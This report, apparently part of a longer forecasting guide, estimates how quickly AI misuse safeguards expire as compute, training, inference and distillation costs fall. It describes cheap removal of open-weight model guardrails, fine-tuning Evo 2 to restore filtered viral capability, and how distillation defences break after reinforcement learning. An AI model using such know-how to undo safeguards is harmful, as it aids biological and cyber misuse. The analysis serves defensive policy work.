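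A longer comparison supports the average. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, a Blackwell chip sold since 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016. That is also a factor of 1.49 a year over nine years. Forecasters can therefore use 1.49 with some confidence over five or ten years, but not over one or two.

The series probably overstates how much compute an outsider could buy, because it uses each chip's advertised peak speed and prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. It also adjusts for inflation, so an attacker whose budget stays at $10,000 in nominal dollars can buy 45% more compute each year, rather than 49%.

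### Why an attacker pays rent

A budget of $10,000 would not buy an H100, but it would rent one for 2,500 hours at $4 an hour. The attacks priced earlier took between half an hour and a few dozen hours on one chip. An attacker's price per operation is therefore the hourly rent divided by the number of operations the chip performs in an hour.

The rent has to cover the chip, the building and the electricity, and it includes the owner's profit. When demand for chips exceeds supply, owners can charge more for the same machine. High rents encourage companies to buy more chips to rent out, which should eventually bring rents back towards the cost of providing the service, but this can take a long time. In spring 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

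SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, also explains why published prices can mislead. Most rental spending goes to contracts that last months or years, with privately negotiated prices. A small attacker would more likely use the on-demand market, which rents chips by the hour. Providers in that market seldom change their prices, so in a shortage the chips may sell out before prices rise.

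### How rents moved in 2025 and 2026

H100 rental prices fell for a long time before a shortage set in. The figures below, in dollars per GPU-hour, come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The index combines prices from many providers.

| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | No figure | 2.65 to 3.30 |
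| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20 to 2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85 to 3.15 | 1.90 to 2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50 to 3.00 | 1.80 to 2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20 to 3.00 | 1.45 to 1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20 to 3.00 | 1.50 to 2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00 to 2.70 |

The midpoint of the price range for one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, returning to its level of almost two years earlier. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from coding agents, image and video generation and open-weight models, while expensive memory chips held back new servers. The composite index barely moved over the same months, so it did not reflect the shortage.

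On-demand prices rose later. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by about 30% on June 1, and Amazon announced an increase of about 20% for reserved blocks of GPU time from July 1 (潘, *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*). Small customers who rented on demand were the most exposed. By September 7, an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the index run by Ornn, a compute trading platform, up from $2.69 a month before (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The earlier conversions assumed $4 an hour, so those costs are slightly high for 2026.

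Renters also gained much less than buyers from the switch to newer chips. On the same day, Ornn's rental price for a B200, a Blackwell chip, was $6.75, about 2.1 times the price of an H100. The B200 is rated at a little over twice as many operations per second, so a renter who switched got roughly the same amount of computing per dollar. At Epoch AI's purchase prices, a buyer got about 1.8 times as much computing per dollar from the closely related GB200 as from the H100.

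Posted prices show the same split between generations. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median on-demand price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the rise for the newest group may come from changes in which chips and providers were listed each month.

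The shortage may now be ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in late 2026. A few weeks of falling rental prices don't establish a trend, but they show how quickly the market can change.

### What a year of rising rents does to the forecast

Let s be the yearly factor from software progress and p the yearly factor by which the price of an operation falls. The combined rate of decline is

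**g = s × p**

With s = 3 and p = 1.4, g is 4.2, and a $1 million barrier lasts 3.2 years against an attacker with $10,000. If rents rise by 40% in the first year, p for that year is 1/1.4, or 0.71, and g falls to 2.1. If prices then resume their old rate of decline from the higher level, the barrier lasts 3.7 years.

In general, if rents rise by a factor r in a year when they would normally have fallen by a factor p, the delay in years is

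**delay = ln(p × r) / ln(g)**

For a safeguard whose cost falls only with the price of computing, g is 1.4 and the delay is two years, because the price rose for one year and takes another to come back down. A shortage causes less delay when attackers' methods improve faster.

The delay is permanent only if rents never return to their old path. If they return to that path when new supply arrives, the shortage delays only the expiry dates that fall within it, and an expiry date in 2030 does not change. Even a large rise in rents doesn't matter for cheap attacks. The $79 upper estimate for undoing the filter on the largest protein model would become $111, which an amateur could still pay.

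From late 2023 to March 2026, the composite index for the H100 fell by a factor of about 1.4 a year, while the one-year contract price fell by a factor of about 1.1 a year. For a horizon of three years or more, 1.4 is therefore still a reasonable central value for p, with 1.1 as a slow case. For a shorter horizon, a forecaster should include a case in which rents do not fall.

### What it costs to retrain GPT-2

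Multiplying s by p assumes that both estimates are right and that their errors do not compound. Comparing what people paid for the same training result in different years provides a direct check. The clearest record is for GPT-2, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, estimated that the original training run cost about $43,000. In July 2024, he reproduced the model with the program llm.c in 24 hours on eight H100s, for $672. By January 2026, his later program nanochat could match GPT-2's score on a set of standard tests in about three hours on the same kind of machine, for about $73.

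The total fall is about 590-fold in seven years, or **2.5-fold a year**. Separately, METR notes that, by some measures, training in the NanoGPT speedrun has become 700 times as efficient since GPT-2, which works out at a similar rate of about 2.4 times a year.

Both rates are slightly below the range of 2.8 to 4.2 that comes from multiplying p = 1.4 by the software rates of 2 to 3 suggested earlier for small budgets. At a rate of 2.5, the $1 million barrier would last 5.0 years, compared with 3.2 years at 4.2.

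Recently, however, the cost has fallen faster than this average. It fell by a factor of about 2.2 a year between the original run and llm.c, and by a factor of about 4 a year between llm.c and nanochat. The last two runs both used eight H100s, so their training times can be compared directly. Training time fell by a factor of 7.9, while the hourly price Karpathy assumed for the machine fell only from $28 to $24. Nearly all of the recent saving therefore came from better methods and data, although the two runs used different tests to decide when they had matched GPT-2.

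GPT-2 is a very small model. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the nanochat run used about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of what GPT-4 took. Some improvements save more in larger runs, so the cost of a more capable model may fall faster. But many skilled people have worked to reproduce GPT-2 cheaply, and a dangerous capability might not attract as much public effort, so its cost may fall more slowly.

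The $73 also leaves out the cost of finding the method. METR estimates from interviews with two frequent contributors to the speedrun that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth $2,400. An attacker who copies the published program pays none of this, but one who wants a capability that nobody has tried to reproduce cheaply would have to pay for some of that work.

### Paying to run the model

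An attacker also has to pay to run the model. This used to be a minor expense, but reasoning models have made it larger. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but every answer adds to the cost of running the model.

Toby Ord has argued that this will be a lasting burden because reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, which cost more to produce. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of the newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight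 months, or roughly fivefold a year.

That rate may not last. Below some size, a model may be unable to do difficult work that takes many steps, however well its developer trains it. Small models trained on the outputs of larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so part of the measured fall may not be real.

To add the two costs, let K be the cost of obtaining the capability, R the cost of running the model on one task and n the number of tasks the attack needs. If K falls by a factor g each year and R by a factor q, then

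**total cost after t years = K / g^t + n × R / q^t**

Suppose it costs $1,000 to undo a safeguard and $50 to run the model on each of 500 tasks. The total is $26,000, of which $25,000 is for running the model. An attacker with $10,000 could afford to undo the safeguard today but not to run all 500 tasks as well. If g is 4.2 and q is 5, that attacker could afford both after about seven months.

For many attacks, n × R will be far smaller. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that running open-weight models on rented GPUs costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are always busy. At those prices, 43 million tokens would cost $5 to $15. A single attacker would leave the chips idle much of the time and so pay more per token, but even ten times as much would be affordable.

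### The falling price of a fixed benchmark result

Gundlach and colleagues made the most careful measurement of how fast running costs fall. They collected each model's lowest price per token from archived web pages dated April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). This gave the cost of taking each whole test, so a model with cheap tokens but very long answers did not look cheaper than it was.

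For each test they fitted the equation

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price for a fixed score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. If β₂ is −1.6, for example, the price falls about fivefold.

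The 5- to 10-fold yearly fall applies to models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the fall was slower by almost a factor of two. The rate also depended on ability. On GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The result for software repairs is much less certain because it is based on only 21 prices.

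Part of the fall came from competition, which cuts sellers' profit margins. To remove this effect, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can offer, so sellers can charge little more than the cost of the chips. They then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation.

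An attacker who runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs would see running costs fall by that factor of 3, adjusted for the change in rents. The total fall would be a factor of about 4.2 in a normal year and about 2.1 in a year when rents rose by 40%. Someone who pays for a hosted model may see a very different price. While GPU rents rose in 2026, token prices plunged, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices to win customers (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). A price war can end, so a forecaster should not project its effect years ahead.

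Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running leading models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on a test of visual puzzles. Running costs can therefore exclude attackers with small budgets when a capability first appears, even if the weights are free. But if the price fell fivefold a year, a $3,000 task would cost $120 after two years and $24 after three.

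## When copying a stronger model or downloading another removes the barrier

Better methods and cheaper chips lower an attacker's costs gradually, but copying can lower them much faster. A developer can train a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. If that developer publishes the weights, anyone can get the cheap model for little more than the cost of running it.

### How distillation works

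In distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns from the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). With language models the process usually has four steps:

1. The student's developer assembles questions and tasks that call on the desired abilities.
2. The teacher answers them, preferably with its reasoning written out.
3. The developer throws out bad answers and pairs the good ones with their questions.
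4. The developer fine-tunes the student on these pairs, and often continues with reinforcement learning.

AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run.

The student's developer saves money because the teacher's developer has already paid for the hardest part. Ordinary text seldom explains how to solve a problem step by step, but a teacher can generate such an explanation for any question it can answer. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a teacher can also supply more than the answer. A photograph may be labelled only "cat", but the teacher's probabilities also show that it looks a little like a fox and nothing like a lorry, so the student learns more from each example.

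DistilBERT is the best-known early case. Google introduced the language model BERT in 2018, and other developers distilled a smaller version the next year because BERT was big and expensive to run, according to Quanta Magazine. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a capability that costs $1 million to train from scratch would cost $30,000 to copy. At g = 4.2, an attacker with $10,000 could afford the copy after about nine months, compared with 3.2 years for training from scratch.

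DistilBERT is a small, older model, and the saving for a modern general-purpose model is probably smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but calls the evidence patchy. One example is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. With a fivefold saving, the $1 million capability would cost $200,000 to copy, and the same attacker would wait 2.1 years.

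Savings can be much larger for a narrow capability, which is often all that an attacker wants. When DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the students needed several times less pretraining compute for a given score on difficult science questions, but hundreds of times less or better on a set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI puts the data for such a distillation at around 4 billion tokens. The last column below applies the earlier conversion from tokens to dollars, assuming one pass through that data:

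| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Science questions (GPQA) | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% | About $13 million |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | About $2,600 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | About $1,100 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | About $560 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | About $120 |

The comparison favors the students, because each began as a pretrained model that Alibaba had already paid for. But an attacker can download such a model too. The scores also show that the method is limited, since smaller students lose more of the teacher's performance. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

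An attacker also has to pay for the teacher's answers. Generating 4 billion tokens would cost roughly $500 to $1,400 at the running costs given earlier for open-weight models. If a hosted teacher charged $10 per million tokens, the same output would cost $40,000, far more than training the student. C_distil depends heavily on whether the teacher is open or hosted. A forecaster who estimates C_distil directly and also applies a catch-up rate that already includes distilled models would count the saving twice.

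### Why the student lacks the teacher's safeguards

A hosted model's content filters and account bans are separate from its weights, so training on its answers doesn't copy them. Refusing dangerous requests is part of the model's own behaviour, but a student model learns to refuse only from examples of refusals, and a developer collecting useful answers has little reason to keep those. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) therefore describes illicitly distilled models as unlikely to retain the teacher's protections, though it presents no tests of such models. The student's safeguards then depend on its own developer, who can add safety training, rather than on the teacher's developer.

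A student model can't learn about a subject directly from a teacher that refuses every question about it, or from one whose developer filtered the subject out of the training data. But the student can still acquire general skills such as reasoning, coding and using software tools, and an attacker can supply the specialist knowledge in the prompt, as with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

### What US companies and agencies alleged in 2026

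On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, tool use and the reasoning that agents need for long tasks. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and details of the requests, in some cases with corroboration from other companies. It discovered MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

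OpenAI made a similar complaint the same month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, through almost 25,000 accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US think tank SCSP, dates this activity to between April 22 and June 5. SCSP treats all these figures as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

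In an advisory published on September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call this copying, known as distillation, the core of these companies' development. They say it makes training a leading model faster and cheaper, but not by how much. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained this way.

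Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those it lists include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the period they give is wrong.

China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. Four of the accused companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, gave no immediate reply when reporters asked for their response (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that later in September, American AI companies warned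 the authorities about sophisticated distillation attacks, and China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

Even if every count is right, the effect on the Chinese models is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, which is 25 times what it took to distil R1 and enough to affect its models. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have yielded only about 1.2 billion tokens. DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies' models, but Anthropic's figures alone do not show that copying was central to DeepSeek's work.

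The history of the gap between American and Chinese models also doesn't show how much copying helped Chinese companies catch up. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or just after late 2024, the earliest date in the advisory. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation", since benchmark scores don't show how much of a model's ability came from the company's own engineering and how much from copying.

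Forecasters often don't need to settle this dispute, because the measured delay before open-weight models catch up already includes any effect of distillation. The dispute matters for predicting how much longer that delay would become if American companies managed to stop the copying.

### How well defences against distillation work

Providers can try to stop copying by controlling access, marking outputs so that they can recognise a copied model later, or altering outputs so that a student model learns less from them. Antidistillation sampling, a well-known example of the last approach, changes the teacher's choice of words in ways meant to mislead a student. Libon and colleagues report that it lowers a student's accuracy by about 40% while lowering the teacher's own by 20%. Few providers would accept that loss, and the protection is fragile. When Libon and colleagues added a simple clean-up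 of the collected text, the student did much better than the original evaluation had reported.

Reinforcement learning after distillation weakens the defence more. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier studies tested the student immediately after distillation, although a real developer would probably continue with reinforcement learning. They trained a student with half a billion parameters on a teacher's mathematical answers, protected by antidistillation sampling at three strengths. The two weaker settings cut the teacher's performance by 10% and 30%. Students trained on these answers did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning they almost matched a student trained on unprotected answers. They also beat a student trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the altered answers had still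 helped. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, and it cut the teacher's performance by 86%.

Javaheri and colleagues found a similar weakness in a defence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use, which is to hide their models' full reasoning and show users a summary. Student models trained on approximate reasoning rebuilt from such summaries performed about as well, after reinforcement learning, as those trained on the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers had no full reasoning from Google's model to compare with. The students given reinforcement learning all had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the tests covered only mathematics, so the result may not carry over to large models that write software.

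Newer defences may be harder to defeat. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes one that distorts the style and structure of the teacher's reasoning. Student models still did badly after a paraphrasing program had reworded the text. However, paraphrasing is a weaker test than the extra training that Javaheri and colleagues used.

Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in refusing whole subjects and in looking for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, and they reportedly prevented a rival from copying its skill in that field. Refusing a whole subject protects it directly and barely affects ordinary users who ask about other things. Detecting patterns is harder because copiers spread their requests over many accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its copying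 requests with those of unrelated customers. Providers seem to recognise most campaigns only afterwards. Martindale adds that a company can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct copying.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend detecting copying, sharing information between companies, and subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive. Limiting the changes to suspects would let a provider make them strong enough to survive further training without making the product worse for other users. How well this works would depend on how accurately the provider can identify the right accounts.

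Small attackers seldom need to copy a hosted model themselves. For those who do, even an imperfect defence can make distillation more expensive. An attacker may need reinforcement learning, the most compute-intensive part of post-training, to repair the damage done by the defence. At the token counts estimated for MiniMax, collecting 4 billion tokens from a hosted model would also take about half a million exchanges, which one person could hardly make unnoticed.

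### The lag between closed and open-weight models

A well-funded company can pay for a stronger model's answers, the training and the failed attempts, and then publish the weights. An attacker can download them without paying for any of that work. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how long open-weight models take to match a capability after a closed model reaches it.

The latest measurement, published on December 3, 2026, is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a common index to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, matched Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on December 1. Earlier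 flagship releases were mostly between two and six months behind, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

Other measurements use different tests. Epoch AI averaged the lag on its capabilities index from January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to compare the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag in cyber capabilities, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

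| What the comparison measures | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2 months | Raschka |
| General ability, Amazon Ergo at release | 6 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months | AI Security Institute, in Semafor |
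| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Open models have a longer lag on private benchmarks, which suggests that familiar tests make them look somewhat better than they are. The lag in the cyber results is also longer than most of the general figures. For a dangerous capability, a lag of six months, with a range of two to ten, is therefore a more reasonable central estimate than the two months of the best recent release.

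All these figures start from the day the public could use the closed model. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier may be longer.

### What protects the leading open releases

There is little public evidence on how well the leading open-weight models resist misuse. Semafor notes that users can remove their guardrails, which agrees with the TamperBench results. The run that cost $2.20 on a model with 8 billion parameters would cost about $14 on a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token, if it needed the same number of tokens. The larger model needs many chips at once and may use them inefficiently, but an amateur could still afford several times that amount.

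Data filtering would be a stronger protection, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer has used it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. A forecaster cannot assume that another company filtered a subject out of its training data just because the safeguarded model's developer did. Testing the released model is the only reliable way to find out.

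### Why the attacker's cost drops in a single day

Until someone publishes an equally capable model, the download route is unavailable, and C₀ is the cost of the cheapest of the other three routes. On release day, C₀ falls to the cost of removing the new model's safeguards. If the barrier was $1 million and the new model costs $100 to unlock, C₀ falls 10,000-fold. At g = 4.2, the same drop would otherwise take 6.4 years. The developer of the original safeguard cannot slow this drop, because someone else releases the new model.

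The timing depends on when closed models first reached the capability, not on when the developer released the safeguarded model:

**date of the drop = date a closed model first had the capability + lag**

Suppose closed models reach a capability in November, and a developer publishes an open-weight model in January with that capability removed. If open models lag closed ones by six months, a rival open model has the capability by May, so the safeguard lasts four months. With a lag of two months, the rival appears in January and the safeguard adds no delay. With a lag of ten months, the safeguard lasts until September. In every case, a $1 million barrier that would otherwise have kept out an attacker with $10,000 for 3.2 years lasts less than a year.

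The lag between the best open and closed models changes unevenly because capabilities arrive with particular releases. It grows while closed models improve and the best open model stays the same, then shrinks when the next strong open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, though it had not changed. A forecast based on the average lag can therefore miss by several months in either direction, so the drop in cost is better forecast as an event with a range of dates than as a faster steady decline.

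### When the lag may widen

Computing power is the main reason to expect a longer lag. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that distillation and other borrowed methods can fully make up for a tenfold difference. American companies are building data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. Leading companies may also use their best models to speed up their own research. However, Chinese developers can rent chips abroad or smuggle them, and China's own chip industry may catch up in the longer run.

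The lag would also grow if leading companies kept their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, because competitors need to query a model to distil it. Defenders would then have more time with the capability before anyone could copy it.

Companies may also stop publishing weights. Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases, and reported that Meta, once the most prominent advocate of open models, planned to keep its next generation closed at first. But other companies have started publishing weights, including Baidu after the success of DeepSeek-R1 and now Amazon with Ergo. Governments could also restrict open weights, although Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

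Measurements so far show no clear widening of the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open models' lag was slightly longer in early 2026 than in October 2025, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days in November was among the shortest on record. Mozilla's figures even suggest that open models are catching up, since the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

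These figures don't cover specialised scientific models. Dozens of companies compete to build general-purpose language models, but few have the reason or the data to build a rival to a genome model like Evo 2. If no other developer is working on a comparable open model, there may be none to download for years, and the cost of undoing the safeguard matters again. For such a model, a forecaster would do better to list the likely developers and check what each plans to publish than to apply a lag measured on chatbots and coding agents.

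## Compute the expiry date and its uncertainty

A forecaster can turn the costs and rates measured so far into an expiry date in five steps:

1. Fix the capability, the attacker and the budget B.
2. Estimate today's cost C and the yearly factor g for undoing the safeguard, for training from scratch and for distilling a stronger model.
3. Calculate T = ln(C/B) / ln(g) for each of these. If C is already at or below B, T is zero.
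4. Estimate when someone will release an equally able model without the safeguard.
5. Take the earliest date, then repeat the calculation with low and high values of every input.

### Why each route needs its own rate

An attacker who trains from scratch can choose a smaller model, a better design and cleaner data each year, so software progress and falling chip prices both lower the training cost. With the central values given earlier, g is 4.2.

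An attacker who undoes a safeguard has to work with the weights the developer released. The model's size is fixed, so the cost per token falls mainly with chip prices. Better fine-tuning can also reduce the number of tokens, or the operations each one takes. If p is again the yearly factor from chip prices and f is the yearly gain from better fine-tuning, then

**g_undo = p × f**

The published rates of software progress come from comparisons between different models, so they do not measure f. If fine-tuning methods did not improve, f would be 1 and g_undo would be 1.4.

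Suppose a model costs $10 million to train, its safeguard costs $40,000 to undo, and distillation would save four-fifths of the training cost. The attacker has $10,000:

| Route | Cost today | g | Years until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the safeguard | $40,000 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Train from scratch | $10 million | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Distil a stronger model | $2 million | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Undoing the safeguard is by far the cheapest route today, but distillation is the first route this attacker will be able to afford. A forecaster who applied 4.2 to every route would conclude that the attacker could afford to undo the safeguard after 1.0 year, about a quarter of the safeguard's actual lifetime.

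The total cost of undoing a safeguard can fall faster than its computing cost, because the attacker also needs skilled labour, whose cost can fall even faster. An AI engineer on Righetti and colleagues' team, who had no background in biology, used the coding agent Claude Code to fine-tune Evo 2 on the viruses its developers had left out. This took a weekend and about $760 in GPU time and agent fees, whereas a specialist had needed several weeks for similar work. The comparison overstates how much the agent helped, since the specialist worked before other researchers published code for fine-tuning Evo 2. But published code also makes the work cheaper for attackers, so a forecaster who includes labour in C should test values of f above 1.

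Some routes have several costs, such as computing and missing data, that fall at different rates. No simple formula gives T for these routes, so the forecaster can add up the costs for each future year and find the first year in which the total is below B.

### The Evo 2 estimate

The EA Forum post behind the rate of 4.2 applies it to Evo 2, which it estimates cost about $10 million to train. The size of the training run gives a rough check on that estimate. Arc Institute, which led the project, reports in *AI can now model and design the genetic code* that Evo 2 trained for several months on more than 2,000 H100s. Three months on 2,000 chips is about 4.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost $10 million at $2.30 an hour and about $17 million at $4. Using the $17 million figure would delay the dates below by less than five months at g = 4.2.

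The post says that at this rate, training a model like Evo 2 would cost less than $100,000 in about four years and less than $10,000 in about six. Both times are too long. The hundredfold fall to $100,000 takes 3.2 years, and the thousandfold fall to $10,000 takes 4.8. Rounding up to whole years would explain the four but not the six, because 4.8 rounds up to five.

The rate may not suit a biological model. The software part comes from language models, and Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* concludes that progress in biology seems to depend more on data availability and quality than on computing. Righetti and colleagues estimate that one biological model, AlphaFold 2, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 cloud prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. That is a fall by a factor of 1.82 a year with no improvement in method.

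| Cost of training Evo 2 from scratch falls below | g = 1.4 | g = 1.82 | g = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 13.7 years | 7.7 years | 3.2 years |
| $10,000 | 20.5 years | 11.5 years | 4.8 years |

These dates are for training from scratch, so they show how long a perfect safeguard on Evo 2 could last. A real safeguard would have to cost about $700,000 to undo today to keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years, according to the post.

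This calculation assumes that the threefold yearly saving in pretraining also applies to fine-tuning, for which there is much less evidence. If the cost of undoing the safeguard falls only with chip prices, the safeguard needs to cost $27,000 to undo today. If fine-tuning also improves by half each year, so that f is 1.5 and g is 2.1, it needs to cost about $93,000. Training from scratch would still cost $135,000 after three years at g = 4.2, so it would not make the safeguard expire sooner. The requirement is therefore probably closer to $27,000 to $93,000 than to $700,000.

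Evo 2's actual filter falls far short of even the lowest figure. The $760 attack was on the version with 7 billion parameters. The same attack on the 40-billion-parameter version would cost about $4,300 if it needed the same number of tokens. Neither figure is the price of full recovery, because Righetti and colleagues stopped the training while the model was still improving, and its gain on viruses it had not trained on was not statistically significant. But an attacker with $10,000 could train the smaller version for more than ten times as long.

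Righetti and colleagues report that other public models already outperform the fine-tuned Evo 2 on certain tasks relevant to misuse. For those tasks, the filter had expired even earlier, because people could download a better model instead of paying to undo the filter or train a replacement.

### Carry the range through to the date

A single value of g produces a single expiry date, which looks much more certain than it is. Epoch AI's review of software progress gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Multiplying these by Epoch AI's factor of 1.49 for chips gives yearly rates of 14.9 for the best guess and 2.98 and 74.5 for the ends of the range. The first column below is the margin, C/B.

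| Margin | Software progress of 2 a year | 10 a year | 50 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |

Using 1.4 for chips instead of 1.49 would lengthen the lifetime in the hundredfold row by three months at most. The disagreement over software matters much more, but a 25-fold difference in software progress changes the lifetime by only a factor of four because the formula uses the logarithm of progress.

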